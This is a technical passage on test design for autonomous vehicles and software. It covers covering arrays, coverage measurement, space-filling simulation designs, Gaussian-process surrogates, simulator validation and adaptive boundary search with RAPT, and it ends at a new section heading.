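An early case is the Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Kuhn and colleagues report that testing every pair of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that made its plans incorrect or kept it from finding a plan, but only about half the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. NIST's page *Autonomous Systems* includes a more recent comparison of test methods for automated driving, by Klück and colleagues (2023). Arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault in the study, while random testing and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment.

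The rule seems most likely to hold for an autonomous system's hand-written code, which has branches like those in avionics. It is less convincing for failures that build up gradually. When obstacles together exhaust the underwater vehicle's battery, for instance, the number of obstacles needed depends only on the vehicle's spare charge. A neural network has no comparable branches. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well for real-time software that depends on sequences of events, and most vehicles run software of this kind. Having several autonomous vehicles in one scenario adds more combinations, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to find the important ones.

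The number of conditions involved in a failure is partly a matter of judgement. In his 2023 talk, Kuhn counts a camera's failure to recognise a white truck against a bright sky as a two-factor problem. NIST describes a fatal crash of the same kind as a combination of four factors, which also include the truck's height and its angle to the car. A team that listed only colour and sky could have covered every pair without reproducing the crash.

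### A test with 28 planted bugs

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which had long supplied analysts to the Pentagon's test office, worked with Sandia National Laboratories to try covering arrays on software with known faults. *Algorithmic Input Generation for More Effective Software Testing* (Epifanovskaya, Meeson and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment. The software was a small module of TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. The module takes 12 inputs, such as the vertical distance to the other aircraft, and returns climb, descend or unresolved.

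The team made 28 faulty versions, each with one small error, such as a "greater than" sign changed to "less than". They reduced each input to between two and ten levels, which left 460,800 combinations. A formal mathematical model of the module supplied the right answer for every test. For comparison, the team also ran sets of random tests of the same sizes:

| Strength | Tests | Bugs caught by the array | Bugs caught by random tests |
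|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 19 |
| 4 | 1,215 | 21 | 23 |
| 5 | 3,607 | 27 | 26 |
| 6 | 11,018 | 27 | 26 |

The two largest arrays caught all but one bug, and the strength-5 array did so with less than 1% of the combinations. But random tests did as well at strength 2 and slightly better at strengths 3 and 4. Epifanovskaya and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from running more tests.

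The arrays had a real advantage with one bug, which no random set caught. It sat in code that the program reaches only with one particular combination of six inputs, and about one random test in 7,200 includes that combination. A random set of 11,018 tests has a 22% chance of missing it, whereas an array of strength 6 must include it. (The arrays of strength 3 to 5 also caught this bug, though they were not certain to.)

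The smallest array did badly partly because it covered the inputs evenly but not the outputs. Of its 100 tests, 95 returned "unresolved" and none returned "descend", so the tests had little chance of exposing errors in the code that produces "descend". The team also started from an input that returned "descend" and changed three values at a time. In each of three attempts, 2,988 such tests caught 27 bugs, as many as the largest array.

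NIST had earlier tested the same module with the same levels and caught every planted bug at strength 5. At strength 2 it caught 53%, compared with 14% in the later study. The bugs were different, and NIST's strength-2 set had 156 tests instead of 100. The detection rate for one set of planted bugs therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

Covering arrays also did modestly better than random tests in other comparisons. In a study that Kuhn describes, NIST looked for settings that could make a simulated computer network seize up. An array of 752 tests found 14 such settings, while random sets of the same size found 10 to 13 on average. The difference was larger when combinatorial tests were compared with tests that engineers had written by hand. A company's 438 tests of subway control software had found 7 bugs. Students using combinatorial methods found 22 with 296 tests,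 though they missed one of the original 7.

### Measuring what a set of tests has covered

Testers can also apply the idea in reverse, by taking the tests they already have and counting the combinations in them. This suits live trials, because nobody can order a dusty night. The team records the conditions on each trip and works out afterwards which combinations occurred. Suppose the truck has made four trips:

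| Trip | Light | Air | Load | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Empty | Normal |
| 2 | Day | Dusty | Full | Normal |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Empty | Jammed |
| 4 | Day | Dusty | Full | Jammed |

Kuhn and colleagues use this pattern to explain their measures. Four two-level factors make 24 pairs of levels, and the trips cover 19 of them, or 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of factors for which all four combinations of levels appear. Two of the six pairs qualify (air with navigation, and load with navigation), which gives 33%. A team that reports "pair coverage" should state which measure it used.

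The list of gaps is more useful than either percentage. The truck has not driven at night in dust, at night with a full load, or at night with normal navigation. It has also not carried a full load in clear air or driven empty in dust. Two more trips could fill all five gaps: an empty truck on a dusty night with normal navigation, and a full truck on a clear night. If no dusty night occurs, the team can simulate the first trip and report that it has no live evidence for that combination.

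By the same arithmetic, one-at-a-time testing of two-level factors covers only 75% of the pairs of levels, however many factors there are. With three levels per factor, coverage falls to 56%.

Large test sets designed for other purposes can do well on this measure. NIST examined more than 7,000 tests that engineers had written to check a spacecraft system's normal operation and responses to faults. The system had 82 variables. The tests covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 99% of the pairs. In such a case, adding a few tests for the gaps may take less work than starting again with a covering array. NIST suggests that for a full system, measuring coverage may be more practical than building arrays.

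On a live trip, a truck may meet a pedestrian in clear air and run into dust an hour later. A log with one line per trip would list pedestrians and dust as a covered pair, although the truck never had to detect a person through dust. Analysts can avoid this by dividing each trip into short segments and counting only conditions that occurred together. Coverage doesn't measure reliability, since a combination counts as covered whether the truck succeeded or failed.

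### Gaps between levels, random failures and unknown answers

The bug that every array missed in the TCAS experiment was a wrong threshold. The correct program checks whether the vertical separation is greater than 600, and the faulty version used 500. The team had tested separations of 299, 300 and 601, where both versions give the same answer. Increasing the strength while using the same values could not have exposed the error, because the versions differ only at separations above 500 and up to 600.

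The team solved the problem by treating the levels as ranges and drawing a random value from the range for each test. At strength 6, this version used 3,837 tests and caught all 28 bugs. Testers of the truck could do the same with speed or load, but they would still need luck to hit a very narrow band of bad values.

A list of levels can easily omit the values that cause a problem, as Lockheed Martin's investigation of damage to a fin on the F-16 fighter shows. Kuhn's account of the test factors lists speeds from Mach 0.4 to Mach 1.2 in steps of 0.1. The conditions that caused the damage included Mach 0.95 and 0.97, and an array built only from the listed speeds would have tested neither.

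A covering array can also miss a fault that appears only some of the time. If a group of people and jammed navigation together make the truck fail in 30% of runs, a single run with both has a 70% chance of going well. Nine such runs would raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to 96%. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) deals with arrays that cover every combination several times, but covering each pair of the truck's levels nine times takes at least 81 runs, as many as trying every combination once. With that many runs, a designed experiment is often the better choice, because analysts can use it to estimate how much each condition changes the failure rate.

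When a run fails, testers still have to find out why. Suppose run 3 of the truck's array fails, with a full load, by day, with a group on the track and navigation jammed. The run contains six pairs of levels, and since none of them appears in any other run, the eight successful runs don't rule any of them out. Four further runs, each changing one factor, would usually identify the cause. If the failure disappears when the team changes the people or the navigation, but persists when it changes the light or the load, theiteration of the group and the jamming caused it. With 12 factors, a failed test contains 66 pairs and 220 triples. *BayesFLo* (2024) describes a way to rank these combinations by how likely they are to have caused the failure, which lets engineers give more weight to inputs they already distrust.

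Finally, testers need to know the correct outcome of each test. The TCAS team could get 11,018 correct answers from a formal model because the module was small and its rules were explicit. Most autonomous systems have no such model. Kuhn and colleagues suggest checks that take less work, such as watching for crashes or building rules into the program that must always hold. In one experiment with smart cards, rules of this kind caught up to 90% of the planted faults. For the truck, a rule might be that it never passes within five metres of a person. That would catch many dangerous runs, but it would miss other failures, such as the truck stopping at the first shadow and never moving again.

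## Simulation experiments and surrogate models

A covering array includes only the levels that testers have listed, so it can miss a fault that occurs between two of them. A simulator can run at any setting, often thousands of times. To make good use of this, testers have to spread the runs across the settings differently than they would in a live test.

### Why live-test designs suit simulators poorly

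Many simulators are deterministic, which means that the same settings always give the same result. Repeating a run provides no new information, whereas in a live test it shows how much the results vary. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) therefore recommends designs without repeated runs for these simulators.

Classical designs also put most of their runs at the extremes of each factor, because that gives the most precise estimate of a straight-line effect. Suppose the simulated truck detects people equally well as visibility falls from 200 metres to 80, then much worse below that. Runs at only 20 and 200 metres will show a decline but not where it begins. When each run takes little computing time, the team can add runs at visibilities in between to find that point.

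Some simulators include randomness, such as sensor noise or a human operator's decisions. If the randomness is large, the guidebook recommends using classical designs with repeated runs.

Defence testers have been slow to adopt the standard methods for computer experiments. Medlin, Avery and Miller report in *Test Design Challenges in Defense Testing* that classical designs are common in live tests, but that these methods are much less common in simulation studies.

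### Building a Latin hypercube by hand

A *Latin hypercube* is a space-filling design that divides every factor's range into as many bands as there are runs and uses each band exactly once. Suppose the team has five runs for two factors, the truck's speed (10 to 60 km/h) and the visibility in dust (0 to 200 metres):

1. Divide each range into five equal bands, numbered 1 to 5.
2. List the speed bands in order: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
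3. Beside them, write the visibility bands in a shuffled order, such as 2, 5, 3, 1, 4.
4. Place each run in the middle of its two bands.

| Run | Speed | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 km/h | 60 m |
| 2 | 25 km/h | 180 m |
| 3 | 35 km/h | 100 m |
| 4 | 45 km/h | 20 m |
| 5 | 55 km/h | 140 m |

The five runs cover five speeds and five visibilities, so if visibility turns out to have no effect, the team still has results at five different speeds.

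Leaving the visibility bands unshuffled, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, also produces a Latin hypercube, but a bad one, because the truck would go slowly whenever the dust was thick and fast whenever the air was clear. Programs therefore generate many shuffles and keep the best by some criterion.

A common criterion is *maximin* distance, which means placing the two closest runs as far apart as possible. With each factor's range scaled to a length of 1, the closest runs are 0.28 apart in the bad design and 0.45 apart in the table, the most possible for any five-run Latin hypercube of this kind.

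Without the Latin hypercube rule, the team could raise the minimum distance to 0.71 by placing one run in each corner and one in the centre. But that design includes only three speeds, and if visibility has no effect, the four corner runs become two pairs of duplicates. A newer criterion, MaxPro, favours designs that stay well spread when analysts drop factors.

*Sobol sequences* are designed for a different kind of evenness, called low discrepancy, in which the share of runs that fall in any box should be close to the share of the space that the box occupies. In two factors, the sequence starts at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which puts one run in each quarter of the square. The next four points put a second run in each quarter, and across all eight there is one run in each eighth of each factor's range. The main practical advantage is that a team with time for more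 runs can extend the sequence, whereas adding a single run to a Latin hypercube breaks its pattern. Sobol sequences are most even when the number of runs is a power of two.

Factors such as the type of cargo have no distances between their levels, so the team needs a variant of the Latin hypercube. A *sliced* Latin hypercube gives each type of cargo its own small Latin hypercube, and together these form a larger one. When some combinations are impossible, a *fast flexible filling* design scatters many random points over the permitted region, groups them into clusters and places one run in each cluster.

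The Department of Defense suggests starting with ten runs per factor, which gives 60 for the underwater vehicle's six obstacle coordinates. If there are also categorical factors, planners multiply this number by the number of combinations of their levels. The rule assumes a fairly smooth response, and the department's guidebook advises more runs when outputs change rapidly.

### The Gaussian-process surrogate

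A surrogate model can be far more portable than the simulator it imitates. Haman and Miller (2022) write in *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data* that the US Navy's torpedo simulator consists of several computers that fill a large room, while a surrogate fitted to its results could be sent in a short email. They recommend a *Gaussian process* for deterministic simulators with continuous outputs.

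This method assumes that similar settings give similar results. A *covariance function* states how similar. A common choice for two settings *x* and *x′* is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)²/λ)

Here τ sets how widely results vary overall, and λ sets how quickly their similarity fades with distance. With several factors, the squared distance between the two settings replaces (x − x′)².

To predict the result at a new setting, analysts need three things:

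- **y**, the results of the completed runs, each minus an overall average μ
- **Σ**, a table of the covariances between every pair of completed runs
- **c**, a list of the covariances between the new setting and each completed run.

The predictions are then

mean = μ + **c**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**y**

variance = τ² − **c**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**c**

The mean is a weighted combination of the completed results, usually with the most weight on nearby runs. The variance starts at τ² and shrinks more when the completed runs are more informative about the new setting.

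Suppose the simulated truck detects a person at 70 metres when visibility is 100 metres, and at 90 metres when visibility is 200. (These figures are invented.) Let μ be 80 metres, τ be 20 metres and λ be 1, with visibility in hundreds of metres. To predict the result at a visibility of 125 metres:

1. Subtract the average, which gives **y** = (−10, 10).
2. Calculate the covariances. Each run has a variance of 400, and the covariance between the two runs is 400 × e⁻¹ = 147. The new setting's covariances with the two runs are 376 and 228.
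3. Solve for the weights **Σ**⁻¹**c**, which are 0.844 and 0.259.
4. The mean is 80 − 8.44 + 2.59 = 74.2 metres.
5. The variance is 400 − (0.844 × 376 + 0.259 × 228), or about 24, so the standard deviation is 4.9 metres.

At 100 metres, the formula returns exactly 70 with a variance of zero, because a simulator run at that distance has already produced that result. At 400 metres, far from both runs, the mean is back to about 80 and the standard deviation to 20. A Gaussian process therefore provides almost no information outside the region its runs cover.

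Analysts usually estimate τ and λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the completed results most probable. Haman and Miller point out that treating these estimates as exact understates the uncertainty. A Bayesian version averages over plausible values instead. For simulators with a little randomness, analysts add a small extra variance, called a *nugget*, so that the curve doesn't have to pass through every result.

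### What happens at a cliff

Autonomous systems often violate the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Suppose the underwater vehicle meets a barrier across its route. The factor is the barrier's width, from 0 to 1,000 metres, and the response is the vehicle's closest distance to its goal. Up to a width of 430 metres, the battery can cover the detour and the vehicle reaches the goal, so the response is 0. If the barrier is any wider, the vehicle turns back as soon as it detects it, 1,000 metres from the goal, and the response jumps to 1,000 metres.

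The team runs the simulator at widths of 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 metres, and gets 0, 0, 0, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000. With widths in kilometres, maximum likelihood puts λ at about 0.05 and τ at about 475 metres. A simple decision tree, which splits the range halfway between the last success and the first failure, provides a comparison:

| Barrier width | Simulator | Gaussian process | Decision tree |
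|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0 m | −113 m | 0 m |
| 450 m | 1,000 m | 215 m | 0 m |
| 550 m | 1,000 m | 785 m | 1,000 m |
| 700 m | 1,000 m | 1,113 m | 1,000 m |

The Gaussian process replaces the abrupt jump with a gradual slope and overshoots on both sides, even predicting a negative distance. At a width of 500 metres, it predicts a 500-metre miss, with a 95% interval from 312 to 688 metres, but the simulator never returns a value in that interval.

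Reducing λ to 0.02 widens the interval at 500 metres enough to include both 0 and 1,000. But at a width of 100 metres, where the response is flat, it also makes the interval about ±540 metres. This happens because a single λ has to describe both the flat stretches and the cliff. Haman and Miller note that covariance functions of this type are unsuitable when the response varies more in one region than in another. Rougher functions from the Matérn family reduce the overshoot but still produce a ramp.

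The decision tree keeps the cliff sharp, but puts it at 500 metres only because that is the midpoint between the runs at 400 and 600. The true position could be anywhere between those runs, and the tree's prediction doesn't show this uncertainty. Trees also approximate a gradual slope with a series of steps. A random forest smooths the steps by averaging many trees, and the spread of the trees' predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

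For deterministic outputs that fall into categories, Haman and Miller recommend trees or copying the result of the nearest run. For random outputs, they recommend a *generalised additive model*, which adds together a smooth curve for each factor. This model is easy to interpret, but it leaves out interactions unless analysts include them, and its smooth curves also blur abrupt changes in the output. For the underwater vehicle, analysts could sensibly use a tree to separate the missions that turn back from those that don't, then fit a Gaussian process within each group.

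To check a surrogate, analysts hold back some simulator runs from fitting and compare their outputs with the surrogate's predictions. The average error can be low even when the surrogate misses an abrupt change in the simulator's output. If the surrogate is badly wrong in 2% of the factor space, 100 held-back runs will include only about two from that region.

### Dividing the variation among factors

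A surrogate can also show which factors matter. *Sensitivity indices*, often called Sobol indices after the mathematician who also devised the sequences, divide the variance of a response among the factors. The *first-order index* of a factor is the share that it explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To calculate the *first-order index* of factor *i*, analysts fix the factor at one value, average the response over all the other factors, and find how much that average varies as the value changes. The *total index* also includes every interaction involving the factor. It is the share of the response's variance that remains, on average, when all the other factors are fixed.

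The equation for the truck's detection distance, 62 − 10L − 14D − 1.75S − 6LD, gives a simple example. Each letter is −1 or +1 equally often, so each term contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance. Light contributes 100, dust 196, speed 3 and the light-dust interaction 36, for a total of 335. The first-order indices are 30% for light, 58% for dust and 1% for speed. The total indices are 41%, 69% and 1%, which add up to more than 100% because the interaction is counted under both light and dust.

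The indices depend on how often each condition occurs. If only one mission in a hundred encounters dust, the first-order index for dust falls from 58% to 27%, even though a dusty night is as dangerous as before. A team that drops factors with low indices should therefore calculate the indices over the conditions it worries about as well as the conditions it expects.

A standard method of calculating both indices for six factors, with 1,000 base samples, takes 8,000 simulation runs. If each run takes an hour, the calculation takes 11 months on one computer. With a surrogate it takes seconds, but if the surrogate has smoothed over an abrupt change in the simulation's output, that error will distort the indices.

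These results can guide live testing. The Department of Defense advises collecting more live data on the inputs that strongly affect the simulator's output, and less on the others. This approach works only if the simulator models the inputs properly. If its sonar model leaves out water temperature, for example, the sensitivity index for temperature will be zero, even if temperature affects the real sonar.

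### Why even spreading fails with many factors

Evenly spread runs quickly become sparse as factors are added:

| Factors | Runs needed for ten positions on every axis | Share of each range spanned by a box holding 1% of the space |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 6 | 1 million | 46% |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 79% |

With 1,000 runs and 20 factors, a box that contains ten runs on average spans 79% of each factor's range. The nearest runs a surrogate uses may therefore have quite different settings from the point it is predicting. Splitting each range in half creates more than a million cells, and 1,000 runs leave at least 99.9% of them empty.

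Most of the space also lies near an edge. With 20 factors, 88% of all settings have at least one factor in the outer 5% at either end of its range, so many predictions come close to extrapolation.

If the vehicle fails only when each of six factors lies in a particular fifth of its range, the failure region is one part in 15,625 of the space, and 1,000 random runs have a 6% chance of hitting it. If only two of the six factors cause the failure, the region is one part in 25, and about 40 of the runs will land in it. A space-filling design can therefore handle many factors if only a few matter, so it helps if the runs stay spread out across those few when analysts ignore the other factors. No design of this kind can reliably find small failure regions that depend on many factors at once.

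### Checking a simulator against live runs

Space-filling runs and surrogates describe the simulator, but only live runs can show how well it represents the real vehicle. Determining this is called *validation*. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, set out its expectations in *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016). Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, had seen testers approve simulators after looking at plots and judging the match "close enough". He asked for formal statistical tests where possible, and for checks on the whole system as well as its parts.

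*Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* (Wojton, Avery and colleagues, 2019), by the test office's analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains how to choose both the live and the simulated runs. The test team decides on the response, the factors and the largest acceptable error, then estimates how much data it needs. For a deterministic simulator, the handbook recommends a hybrid design. Some simulated runs are spread across the factor space, and others use the same settings as a designed live test so that analysts can compare the results directly.

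The response variable should be one that a few live runs can measure well. Detection distance is suitable, but overall mission success usually isn't. The Department of Defense illustrates the problem with a simulator that succeeded in 8 of 22 runs and a live system that succeeded in 1 of 4. Fisher's exact test shows no significant difference (p = 1), but four live runs are unlikely to reveal one. Even if the simulator had succeeded in 16 of 22 runs (73%, against 25% in live tests), the p-value would be 0.10.

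Extra simulated runs do little to make up for a shortage of live ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two distributions by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. With 10 live runs and 1,000 simulated ones, that gap must exceed about 0.432 to be significant at the 5% level. Increasing the simulated runs to a million lowers the threshold only to about 0.429.

When samples are small, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the simulator is right. An *equivalence test* instead requires the team to show that the error is smaller than a stated limit. With large samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

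Comparing averages can also hide errors that cancel. If the simulator overstates the truck's detection distance by 10 metres at night and understates it by 10 metres by day, the averages will agree. Analysts can detect such errors by fitting one regression to all the data, with "live or simulated" as a factor. An interaction between that factor and light shows that the simulator's error differs between day and night.

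When live conditions don't match any simulated run, analysts can use a surrogate to predict each live result and count how many results fall outside the 95% prediction intervals. In 20 live runs, about one should fall outside, and five or more would do so by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The intervals must account for the scatter of live results as well as the surrogate's uncertainty, or a good simulator will seem to fail.

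For teams that want a single score, the guidebook describes one from 0 to 9 that combines how closely the simulator matches the comparison data, how trustworthy those data are, and how much of the intended range they cover. The score helps track progress, but a commander also needs to know the conditions in which the match is poor.

### When the simulator and the live runs disagree

A mismatch between simulated and live results may come from the simulator, chance, or inaccurately recorded live conditions. If the team recorded visibility as 100 metres when it was 60, an accurate simulator will appear to overestimate performance. Rerunning the simulator with the recorded conditions varied within their likely errors is an easy first check.

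DOT&E gave testers three options for when a simulator fails validation or there are too few data to tell. They could set it aside and consider whether they could correct it, collect the missing data, or report the results, state clearly which areas lacked validation, and consider more live testing. A simulator may also be valid in some conditions but not others. DOT&E called it "extremely dangerous" to extrapolate to conditions where the main physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly.

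A team can't validate a corrected simulator with the same live runs it used to correct it. Suppose the simulator predicts that the truck will detect a person at 60 metres on a dusty night, but three live runs give 31, 35 and 33. Engineers can weaken the simulated camera until the prediction is 33, but they then need new live runs to check the new version, preferably under somewhat different conditions. Alternatively, analysts can leave the simulator unchanged and fit a second surrogate to the differences between live and simulated results. This correction is reliable only under conditions similar to those of the live runs.

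The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) incorporated and cancelled the 2016 guidance. Under the manual, the services' test agencies may not approve a simulator until testers have validated it for its intended use and region of the operational envelope. The manual also requires a repeated cycle of predicting, testing live and refining the simulator. But live data are hardest to get where simulation is most attractive, for threats and large battles that testers cannot stage.

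### An Army experiment with surrogate surfaces

An Army Research Laboratory experiment shows that surrogate models are promising for autonomous systems, but also that some of the evidence is far removed from real vehicles. *Use of Modal Analysis and Surrogate Solution Surfaces* (Debroux, 2018) treats an autonomous system as a black box with several modes of behaviour, such as following a route or avoiding a collision. Debroux expected each mode to appear as a distinct zone on a surface that plots output against inputs, with steep slopes between zones.

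For the trial, he used a mathematical function with two inputs, shaped like a ripple around a central peak, and added three flat zones to represent modes. A full grid of 201 by 201 settings took 40,401 calculations. A surrogate program that spaced its runs unevenly needed 1,099, or 2.7% as many, and the slopes of its surface still revealed all three zones. A harder version, with a small zone inside a larger one, took 3,609 calculations.

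The saving depends on how fine the grid is, and Debroux accepts that a coarser one might have been enough. The surrogate also distorted the zones somewhat, even though its median squared error was below 0.0001. The median can be this low even when errors are large in a narrow band of settings along a boundary.

He proposed recalculating the surface during a mission to see whether a system that learns is shifting its boundaries, and illustrated this with zones that shrink over time. He expected the method to work with more inputs but did not test this, and warned that steep slopes might be harder to recognise when inputs depend on one another. Spreading 1,099 runs evenly over two inputs gives about 33 positions per axis. The same density over the underwater vehicle's six obstacle coordinates would take 1.3 billion runs, so a practical search would have to concentrate its runs near the boundaries.

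## Adaptive search for performance boundaries

The underwater vehicle's six obstacle coordinates are already too many to cover by spreading runs evenly, so testers need a way to put most of their runs near the boundaries before they know where the boundaries are. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre that does much of its work for the US military, built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to do this. RAPT runs the vehicle's own decision software in a simulator and uses the results of each batch of missions to choose the next. After the last batch, it produces a ranked list of candidate missions for a test range, which can run only a few of them live.

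### Why testers look for boundaries

Testers learn little from a run whose outcome they can predict. In information theory, a run with a 50% chance of success yields one bit of information, while a run with a 99% chance yields 0.08 bits on average, so testers need about 12 runs of the second kind to learn as much as they would from one of the first.

Testing under the worst conditions is a common alternative. Mullins (2018), RAPT's lead algorithm designer, argues in the doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* that this does not fully describe a vehicle's performance, because failures can also occur in conditions that look easy. Most earlier search programs for autonomous vehicles looked for collisions. They needed a function that measures how close a mission came to failure, so that the search could move step by step towards a crash. Such a function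 is hard to design when the outcome changes abruptly, as when a vehicle turns for home because its battery estimate fell just short. Many of these programs also stopped at the first failure or used their remaining runs to refine it.

RAPT instead searches for places where similar missions end differently. This can reveal several kinds of change, including a switch from success to an unnecessary retreat. Comparing two nearly identical missions with different endings also gives an engineer a clue to the cause.

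### How the search works

The search has six steps:

1. Testers list the factors and their ranges. RAPT's documents call the resulting factor space the *state space*.
2. Testers define a *score tree*. At the top are overall results such as mission success and safety success. Below them are narrower results, such as whether the vehicle reached each waypoint, and at the bottom are measured quantities, such as its closest distance to a waypoint. Thresholds and logical rules connect the levels.
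3. The program simulates a first batch of randomly chosen missions.
4. It fits a surrogate model to the scores so far.
5. It proposes many new missions at random and uses the surrogate to rate how informative each would be, without simulating them.
6. It simulates the highest-rated missions, adds their scores to the data and returns to step 4, until the allotted runs are used up.

The rating in step 5 has to balance two aims. If the program considered only uncertainty, it would end up covering the space evenly. If it considered only steep changes, it would keep returning to the first cliff it found. In the version that Mullins and colleagues published in 2017, the surrogate is a Gaussian process, and the rating multiplies the two quantities together:

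information(*x*) = |∇μ(*x*)|^*g* × σ(*x*)^*v*

Here μ is the surrogate's prediction, ∇μ is its slope and σ is its uncertainty, which is small near completed runs. Testers choose the exponents *g* and *v*. A larger *g* favours steep changes, and a larger *v* favours unexplored regions.

The vehicle that meets a single barrier shows how the rating behaves. In six runs spaced 200 metres apart, it reached its goal at widths up to 400 metres and turned back at 600 or more. With the Gaussian process fitted earlier to those six runs, and both exponents set to 1, three proposed widths score as follows:

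| Proposed width | Slope (metres of miss per metre of width) | Uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 5.95 | 96 m | 571 |
| 600 m | 3.3 | 0 m | 0 |
| 700 m | 0.65 | 98 m | 64 |

The surrogate is steep at 600 metres, but the simulator has already run there, and a repeat would add nothing. Uncertainty is slightly higher at 700 metres than at 500, but the slope is much gentler. The program therefore picks 500. The vehicle turns back in that run, so the boundary must lie between 400 and 500 metres. If the next two runs fall near the middle of the remaining gap, at 450 and then 425, they narrow it to 25 metres. That makes nine runs in all, compared with 41 evenly spaced runs for the same precision.

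The surrogate only has to be accurate enough for choosing the next test point. Here it predicted a gradual change in performance where the real change was abrupt, but it predicted the location correctly.

### Turning runs into boundaries

When the search ends, RAPT has a large table of missions and scores, but it must still identify which missions lie beside a boundary.

It first sorts the missions into *performance modes*, or distinct kinds of outcome. With pass/fail scores for mission and safety, there are four modes: the vehicle succeeds at both, only the mission, only safety, or neither. For continuous scores, the mean-shift clustering algorithm groups scores that lie close together, and each group is treated as a mode.

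Missions with the same outcome can lie in separate parts of the factor space. For example, the vehicle may turn back because of an obstacle near the launch point in some missions and near the goal in others. A second algorithm, DBSCAN, separates these groups by joining missions that lie close together. It suits the task because testers do not have to specify the number or shape of the groups beforehand.

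Finally, for each mission in one group, the program finds its nearest neighbour in a group with a different outcome. If the two are close enough, they form a *boundary pair*. The distance between them measures how precisely the search has located the boundary at that point, and RAPT ranks missions by this distance. *Determining performance of autonomy decision-making engines*, a patent on the method, describes using the ranked list to modify the software and to choose live tests.

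The 2017 paper also tried a simpler way of handling continuous scores, which keeps only the tenth of missions where the response is steepest and groups those. To compare the two ways, the team used three artificial functions whose boundaries it knew. One was a landscape of peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs with two inputs. The others consisted of flat plates at different heights, with two inputs and three. The team applied both methods to large Latin hypercube samples, so that a poor search could not spoil the comparison:

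| Test function | Steepest tenth: precision | Steepest tenth: recall | Mean shift: precision | Mean shift: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape, two inputs | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Plates, two inputs | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Plates, three inputs | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

Precision is the share of runs labelled as boundary runs that were near a boundary, and recall is the share of runs near a boundary that the method labelled. On the landscape, half the runs that mean shift labelled were false alarms. On the plates, it raised no false alarms, but with three inputs it missed about 40% of the boundary runs. Its recall on the three-input plates was clearly worse, although Mullins and colleagues conclude that mean shift has better precision and recall when outputs are discrete.

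### A faster search with nearest neighbours

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long to process. Mullins replaced it with a simpler rating based on the completed runs nearest to each proposed mission:

information(*x*) = σ_K(*x*)^*g* × d_K(*x*)^*v*

In this formula, σ_K is the variance of the scores among the nearest runs, and d_K is their average distance from the proposed mission. A mission rates highly if the nearest runs are far away and their scores vary widely. The search's computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of runs. In a trial with 3,000 runs of the three-input plates, the new search took about 2 seconds, compared with 33 for the Gaussian process.

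When outcomes are categories, the program measures disagreement as the share of pairs of neighbours whose outcomes differ. If the five nearest missions include three successes and two failures, six of the ten possible pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.6. If all five succeeded, the disagreement is 0, and the measure does not direct new runs there, however few the region has had. The program can therefore miss a small pocket of failure that none of its early runs sampled.

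Distance is also misleading when some factors do not matter. Two missions that differ only in the position of an obstacle the vehicle never meets will look far apart. A later version fits a decision tree to the results, estimates how much each factor matters, and shrinks the scale of the unimportant ones. Mullins tested this by adding up to ten useless inputs to the three-input plates. The precision of the plain nearest-neighbour search fell by about 90%, to roughly the level of even sampling, while that of the scaled version fell by about 15%.

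### How many runs the search saves

In the 2017 comparison, the Gaussian-process search beat Latin hypercube sampling on every measure. It covered nearly all of the two-input plates' boundary with fewer than half the runs. The dissertation repeated the comparison against a Sobol sequence, and gives the number of runs each method needed to converge, which the 2017 paper defines as having runs close to 90% of the known boundary:

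| Test function | Sobol sequence | Gaussian-process search | Nearest-neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape, two inputs | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Plates, two inputs | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Plates, three inputs | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The search saved few runs on the landscape, where many of the changes are gradual. On the plates, which have sharp edges, the nearest-neighbour version needed a little under half as many runs as the Sobol sequence.

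The nearest-neighbour search needed 24 times as many runs when one input was added. Much of the increase is geometric. With two inputs a boundary is a line, and placing a run at every hundredth of the range takes about 100 runs. With three inputs it is a surface, which takes about 10,000. Sampling the whole space uniformly at the same spacing would take 10,000 runs with two inputs and a million with three, so a perfect search would in effect remove one input from the problem. With six obstacle coordinates and ten positions on each axis, it would still need about 100,000 runs instead of a million. Mullins and colleagues say that the search does not solve the problem of exponential growth.

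Mullins also included LOLA-Voronoi, an established adaptive method. It did little better than even sampling because it is designed to choose runs that make a surrogate accurate everywhere, including places where nothing changes abruptly.

### A simulated mission with 18 factors

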